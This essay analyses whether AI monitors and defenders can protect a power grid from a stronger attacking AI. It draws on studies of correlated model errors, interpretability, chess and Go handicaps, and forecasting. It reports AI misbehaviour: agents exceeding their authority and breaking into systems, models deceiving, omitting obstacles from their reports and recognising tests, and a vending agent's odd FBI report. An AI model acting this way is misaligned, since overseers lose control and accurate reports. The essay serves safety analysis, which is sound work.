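With a 10% chance of a shared fault, doubling the number of safeguards from five to ten reduces the attacker's chance of success by less than three percentage points. Halving the chance of a shared fault instead would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 12.8% to 8%. The 10% figure may be too optimistic against an intelligent attacker, which could search for the shared fault and exploit it every time.

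Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. In a second set of 349 models, tested on questions that often had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

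An operator who buys models from two companies may not get two independent checks. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. The most capable models, which the operator would most want as monitors, may therefore have the most similar errors.

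These results don't translate directly into a figure for the table, because a monitor that chooses between "attack" and "no attack" can be wrong in only one way, and the operator needs to know how often two monitors fail on the same case. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they asked 20 models to rate how well applicants suited various jobs and compared the ratings with a person's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 a perfect match. The true figure may be lower, because a mistake by the human rater would look like an error shared by every model.

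They also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' choices had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have failed to get an interview anywhere, but in the simulation about 20% failed. Some of them were no doubt unsuitable, so the models may have been right to agree, but using 20 separate models clearly gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

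Some apparent errors also come from bad tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and some of that agreement arose because the test was flawed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models made some of the same errors with high confidence, but that comparison used only 46 questions, and the overlap could have been chance. All these studies tested older models on exam questions or job applications, so they can't show how often current models would miss the same attack.

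A weaker, trusted model may also misjudge a stronger one. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when it doesn't know the answer. A trusted but weaker monitor might therefore reject the strong model's best warnings.

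The operator's defenses would be more independent of each other if they combined AI with safeguards that fail for different reasons. A mechanical relay has no training data, and an engineer who phones the substation can learn things that no model received as input. Each of these safeguards may work less well on its own than another AI monitor would, but still add more protection.

### Looking inside the model

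An operator who could see what a model was working towards wouldn't need to understand every answer. The simplest way to look is to read the model's chain of thought, but the model writes that text itself and may leave out what matters.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned, meaning more likely to behave as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The more capable model therefore appeared better behaved, but one of the main ways to confirm this had become less reliable. OpenAI concluded that developers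 need methods of checking models beyond reading their reasoning.

Researchers are trying to inspect the calculations a language model performs before it replies. The model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers. Researchers can record these numbers and look for patterns that appear when, for example, the model makes a statement it has learned is false. If such a pattern were reliable, operators could use it to detect lies even on subjects they didn't understand.

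In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and its training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. This suggests that access to more than the model's messages helps a great deal, though the training data may have helped as much as the internal workings. The teams also knew they were looking for something. Disloyalty that arose by accident in a more capable model might look different internally from an objective that people had trained into it.

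Access is also a practical problem. A grid operator that rents a model over the internet can't examine its internal workings and has to rely on the developer's inspection. The operator could run an open model on its own computers and hire specialists to study it, but that model might be less capable than the best commercial ones.

### What the developers found in 2026

Few operators could inspect a model themselves, so most would depend on what its developer reports. OpenAI's results changed quickly between versions. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model would exceed its authority when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

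A perfect test score can still leave a meaningful risk. If a model stays within its authority in all 300 test cases, a true failure rate of 1% remains plausible. At that rate, an agent that carried out 1,000 tasks a day for the grid operator would exceed its authority about ten times a day.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

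The decision is some evidence that a developer can find such faults and act on them at a commercial cost. It also shows that a good result for one version doesn't carry over to the next. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's findings that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. An operator relying on such a model to list its network's weaknesses would have particular reason to worry about omissions.

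Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Until August, the company had rated this risk "very low" for its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its security tests. The company kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 in November, and thezvi tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

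The evidence on whether Opus 5.5 can be trusted is mixed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations, and that outside evaluators, including METR, tested it before release. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in normal use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. This matters to the grid operator even if the model has no hostile aims of its own, because an intruder with a stolen account could give it instructions.

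The argument behind the rating also relies partly on the models' limited abilities. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do harm unnoticed. The second claim will become harder to defend as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have underestimated those capabilities, that they could change suddenly as models grow, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The company wrote in a later post that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

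"Low" is also a judgement about releasing a model to customers who use it for many purposes, under Anthropic's monitoring. It doesn't show that one model should guard a national grid, where a single betrayal could do far more than 18 times the harm of a missed weakness. Anthropic wants higher standards for its next generation. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that in November the company postponed the start of training by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its safeguards and alignment standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution.

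As a similar precaution, the grid operator could keep using a version it had tested thoroughly and adopt new ones only after they passed the same tests. If the tests took six months, the operator's AI would always be at least six months behind the newest models.

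## If the attacker's AI is stronger, whom does complexity favour?

If the regional grid operator spends six months testing each new model, it will sometimes face an attacker with a better one. Complexity might then help the operator by making everyone's plans so unreliable that extra skill hardly matters, or it might help the attacker by filling the network with weaknesses that only the stronger side can see.

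### The case that complexity narrows the gap

Barak and Edelman make the fullest case for the first answer. They think people defending their institutions would have AI too, so the contest would be between a long-term AI, with a strategy of its own, and humans aided by short-term AI, which only does particular pieces of work. In their view, people usually picture the wrong contest, one like a chess game between an engine and a human playing alone, which the engine would win.

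They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful long-term AI, but argue that it could take over only if long-term AIs were the only powerful ones in several key domains. If short-term AI is about as powerful in those domains, people can use it to keep up.

Barak and Edelman expect people to keep up mainly because skill brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. Beyond the prediction horizon, even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb, so extra intelligence doesn't help there. They cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, who advises skipping questions that are easy or impossible and working on those in between.

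They apply the same reasoning to strategy. A chess engine may sacrifice its queen because it has searched a huge tree of moves and countermoves, which works because the rules limit what can happen next. No such rules limit what thousands of people might do, so if a plan depended on them, most of the tree would be wrong. They therefore expect AI to have a much larger advantage over humans as an engineer than as a chief executive.

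Barak and Edelman also doubt that developers can easily train AI for long-range strategy. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Suppose the reward comes only at the end and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The system would finish a 1,000-step task and earn the reward only about once in 23,000 attempts. A company can't repeat a decade of decisions that many times, the way a chess program can replay a position.

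This part of the argument is weaker now than when it was written in 2022. At that time, reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games. Developers have since used it to train models for mathematics, programming and long computer tasks, often by rewarding progress along the way. The argument about prediction doesn't depend on how developers train AI.

### What Swedish army tests show

Barak and Edelman use data from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) as evidence. The Swedish army tested about 90% of men born between 1951 and 1980, mostly at age 18, and scored their cognitive ability from 1 to 9. Psychologists also interviewed those who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score. The economists in the data are academics.

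| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Average leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |

Barak and Edelman point out that politicians and chief executives make longer-range decisions than doctors and lawyers, and often earn more, but have lower cognitive scores. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leading a company or country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of those scores.

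The data give this argument little support. They show who gets these jobs, which may differ from who does them well. Among chief executives, cognitive scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7. Running a larger company means dealing with more people and probably planning further ahead, so this comparison counts against the argument.

Leadership also takes more than one ability. Chief executives of big companies have the highest leadership scores in the table, well above the economists'. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), which also studied Swedish men, found that chief executives differed from other highly skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population for a combination of cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. But these traits were only weakly related to pay and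 company size, which gives Barak and Edelman some support.

The hardest inference to justify is the one from these men to a superintelligence. Doctors and mayors differ by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a small gap within the human range, and a superintelligent attacker would be far outside that range. A company choosing between two candidates often has to give up some charm to get more intelligence, but a superintelligent attacker might not face that tradeoff.

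### What a thousandfold advantage buys

The pinball calculation gives the first answer a firmer basis. Suppose a forecast starts with an error *e*, which grows by a factor *g* at each step, and becomes useless when the error reaches *T*. The forecast lasts *N* steps, where *e* × *g*^*N* = *T*, so *N* = log(*T*/*e*) / log *g*. Measuring *k* times more precisely divides *e* by *k*, which adds log *k* / log *g* steps.

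In Heninger's version of pinball, the error grows about fivefold at each bounce. A thousandfold better measurement therefore lets the player predict about 4.3 more bounces (log 1,000 / log 5), whether they could previously predict three or seven.

But this result depends heavily on how fast errors grow:

| Growth of the error at each step | Extra steps from a thousandfold better measurement |
|---|---|
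| Fivefold | 4.3 |
| Twofold | 10 |
| 10% | 72 |

Nobody knows which row best describes a grid operator or a government. Some important things may also change more predictably than a pinball. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay, objected that economic growth and technological progress have continued for a long time without settling into a fixed pattern, and that an AI could plan around such trends and fill in the details later. Barak answered that a simple rule can capture most of a predictable trend and that the rest is noise, so a more complex forecast gains little. Kosoy was not convinced, because she thinks slow and fast processes influence each other in ways that a good planner could use.

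### When four steps are enough

Heninger and Johnson replied to Barak and Edelman in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). They agree that chaos limits what intelligence can achieve, but doubt that humans with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. They think Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that the difference in skill is smaller than one might expect, but doesn't show that it is close to zero.

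They also point out that long-range decisions don't need less skill, since finding a good rule of thumb for a chaotic system can be very hard. But a little more intelligence helps most with predictions between the easy and the very distant. It helps little with easy predictions, which both sides get right, or with very distant ones, which both get wrong.

The pinball figures show how much can happen in that middle range. A player who places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about 3.3 bounces, while one who is a thousand times more precise can predict about 7.6, more than twice as many.

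Suppose a chain of six events would black out a city. The attacker can foresee the blackout before starting the chain, but the grid operator recognises the danger only when the blackout is three steps away. If the operator needs five steps to bring another power station into use, it will be too late, and the attack will succeed because the attacker could see further ahead.

With enough slack to respond in two steps, the operator would stop the same attack without seeing any further ahead. The lead would also be useless if the chain had ten events, because the attacker couldn't foresee the result either. If it had two, both sides would foresee the result and only the operator's speed would matter. A four-step lead is therefore most dangerous when only the attacker can foresee the harm at the start of the chain, and the defender needs more warning than its own forecasts give.

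This assumes that the attacker wants a particular result, not just any large blackout.

### The case that complexity widens the gap

Pinball is complex because errors grow quickly. A power network is complex in a different way. It has many connections, and a clever enough engineer could work out what most of them do. This kind of complexity gives the stronger side more to discover.

Suppose the operator's AI understands 99% of the interactions between pairs of components, and the attacker's AI understands 99.9%, including everything the operator's AI understands. The interactions that only the attacker's AI understands are then 0.9% of the total. Suppose also that one interaction in a thousand is dangerous.

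| Components | Pairs | Interactions only the attacker understands | Dangerous ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 45 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,496 | 4.5 |

The gap between the two AIs is the same in every row. The attacker's better understanding gives it almost no advantage in the smallest network, but in the largest it can expect to find four or five dangerous interactions that the operator doesn't know about.

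A stronger attacker could also choose situations where its skill matters, as expert pinball players do. In the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, another reader argued that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would make simple, short plans that used its strengths, such as hacking, instead of elaborate long-range ones. In that case, Barak and Edelman could be wrong about who would win even if they are right about forecasting.

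Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk, reaches a similar conclusion from a sceptical starting point. It accepts that intelligence has diminishing returns and rejects the idea that an AI could start a civil war through a long chain of odd, trivial actions. But it also imagines a company the size of Google whose employees could share thoughts, remember everything they wanted to and think a hundred times faster than normal people. Given enough time, such a company could be an existential threat even without miraculous foresight. Most of its advantage would come from speed and coordination, to which the argument about forecasting barely applies.

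Nintil also quotes the writer Gwern, who points out that small advantages can have large effects in competitions. A chess player who chooses slightly better at each move, for example, is almost certain to win. Suppose the attacker would win 60% of its encounters with the operator in a predictable world, and complexity reduces this to 52%. The attacker would still have a 66% chance of winning most of 101 encounters and a 90% chance of winning most of 1,001. Complexity therefore makes each encounter nearly even, but a long enough series still favours the stronger side. This calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and that neither side learns from them. It also doesn't apply if the operator can recover from most defeats, or if a single defeat would be final.

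### Three kinds of game

AI Impacts uses three games to show how the value of intelligence varies. In tic-tac-toe, an ordinary adult can always force a draw, so a superintelligence would have no advantage. In chess, the best machines have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan many bounces ahead.

Defending a power grid has elements of tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball. A disconnected substation is like tic-tac-toe, because even a superintelligence can't send commands through a cable that doesn't exist. The hidden interactions between a thousand components are more like chess, and the public's reaction to a week without power may be closer to pinball. Making a contest less like chess and more like either of the other two games would help the weaker side, although this is an inference from the comparison, and institutions don't divide neatly into these three types.

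### Chess teams

Chess offers decades of evidence on humans who work with machines. Barak and Edelman write that in the "advanced chess" tournaments of the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines alone. Skill at using the machines could matter more than skill at chess. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with their own engines.

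Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament of this kind since chess engines made another leap with AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. They presume that the human member of a team would now be unnecessary. The lack of tournaments is weak evidence for this, but the presumption is reasonable because a player who overrules a modern engine is usually making a mistake.

Human judgement may therefore improve the work of the defenders' AI for a while and then stop helping. It should help for longer than it did in chess, because a chess engine sees the whole board, while the operator's engineers know things about their network that no model has been given. But it could still stop helping, and the operator might not notice without a tournament to compare the AI's results with and without the engineers.

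There is also some hope for the weaker side in chess, where a further advantage in skill rarely produces a win once both sides play well enough. Top engines nearly always draw when they start from the normal position. Strong correspondence players, who may consult engines and have days to think, also draw nearly every game. A draw would be an excellent result for a defender, because the grid would still be running. But the comparison holds only if the defender's AI is close to perfect play, and nobody knows what perfect play would be in a conflict between institutions.

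### A knight ahead

Defenders may also have more people, money and equipment than the attacker. Chess players can test how much skill such a lead offsets by having the stronger side start without some of its pieces. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him various small advantages. Nakamura drew three and lost one.

Chess engines can now overcome much larger handicaps. Since 2024, versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. Its developers trained these versions specifically for handicap games. The engines tend to avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated, which gives the human more chances to make mistakes. The human usually does best by exchanging pieces and simplifying the position, because an extra knight becomes more valuable as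 other pieces leave the board. Humans also do better in slower games.

These games are the clearest evidence for the second answer. The stronger side deliberately makes the game more complex, and the weaker side does better by simplifying it and taking more time, which is a form of slack.

But the grandmasters play without help. A grandmaster who was a knight ahead and could consult even an ordinary engine on a phone should win easily. The operator would be in that position if it had a large lead in resources and AI good enough to exploit that lead. It would also face difficulties that chess players don't, since an attacker can hide its moves, make several at once and bribe someone to disable a defence.

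Weaker players also sometimes beat stronger machines by exploiting a blind spot. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program played Go badly but learned to beat KataGo in most games this way. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. This is close to what Barak and Edelman hope for, because a narrow tool helped a human beat a much stronger player. But the researchers could practise against KataGo as often as they liked, and the operator could do the same only if it had a copy of the attacker's AI.

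### Forecasting the near and distant future

Forecasting tournaments come closer to testing Barak and Edelman's claim about horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI models and people for the probabilities of future events and scores them by the average squared difference between their probabilities and the outcomes. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, scored 0.081, and the best AI model scored 0.101. By extending the trend in a straight line, the institute estimated that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

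A system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in another contest on short-range questions, the summer 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. These results are more than a year old, and newer models are probably better. Even so, the results show that a machine can do far more calculation than a human without forecasting far better, which fits the first answer.

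There is much less evidence about long-range forecasts. A forecast made in 2025 about 2030 can't be scored yet, and researchers can't simply test a model on past events, because its training data may include the answers. The evidence from human forecasters is mixed. Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts approached chance about five years ahead. In a later study of forecasts for up to 25 years, he and his colleagues found that specialists still beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. How quickly skill stops helping therefore depends on the subject.

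Forecasters also differ from attackers in that they only observe. An attacker that predicts a blackout can help cause it, and the operator can act on a forecast of disaster to prevent it.

### AI in charge of a business

Barak and Edelman's doubts about an AI chief executive are also becoming testable. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,200, while the one human who tried it reached $844. But some of the model's runs collapsed, including one in which it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

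A later version simulates a full year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, the best result up to then. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so even in this simple business, a more skilled model could earn much more.

Real customers were harder to handle. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Newer models with better tools were mostly making a profit by the end of that year. But when The Wall Street Journal tried the system in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it, partly with forged company documents, to give away its stock, and it lost more than $1,000.

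These failures don't show that chaos limits what an AI manager can achieve. The models forgot things, accepted false claims and gave in to pressure, and developers can probably fix much of that. The reporters' success does give Elkus some support, since ordinary people cheated a machine that had far more knowledge than they did. But the vending machine was a tiny business whose customers wanted free snacks. An institution under attack has thousands of employees, conflicting aims and an opponent that may spend months preparing. Nobody has yet run the comparison Barak and Edelman proposed, between an AI-run institution and a human-run one with good AI advisers.

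### When each answer holds

Complexity is most likely to narrow the gap when the attacker needs a particular result that depends on many people's reactions over a long time. Forecasting errors then grow too large for even a much better forecaster to handle. The defenders also need enough spare capacity to respond to dangers they can foresee, and AI good enough that the attacker's extra skill rarely matters, as when a weaker chess engine draws with a stronger one. They also benefit if the attacker gets few chances and they can recover from a defeat.

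Complexity is most likely to increase the attacker's advantage when the danger lies in connections that a stronger AI could understand beforehand. The attacker also benefits from being able to choose the time and place, finish before the defenders can respond, and try many times. An attacker that only wants disruption needs even less foresight, so the argument about long horizons gives defenders little reassurance in that case.

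The operator can partly choose which conditions apply. Suppose it divides its 1,000 components into ten blocks of 100 that can't affect each other, so that the number of pairs that can interact falls from 499,500 to 49,500. With the same two AIs as before, the attacker can expect to find about 0.45 dangerous interactions that the operator has missed, instead of 4.5. If these interactions occur independently, the chance that there is at least one falls from 99% to 36%. To get the same reduction by improving its AI, the operator would have to cut the share of interactions it misses from 1% to about 0.19%.
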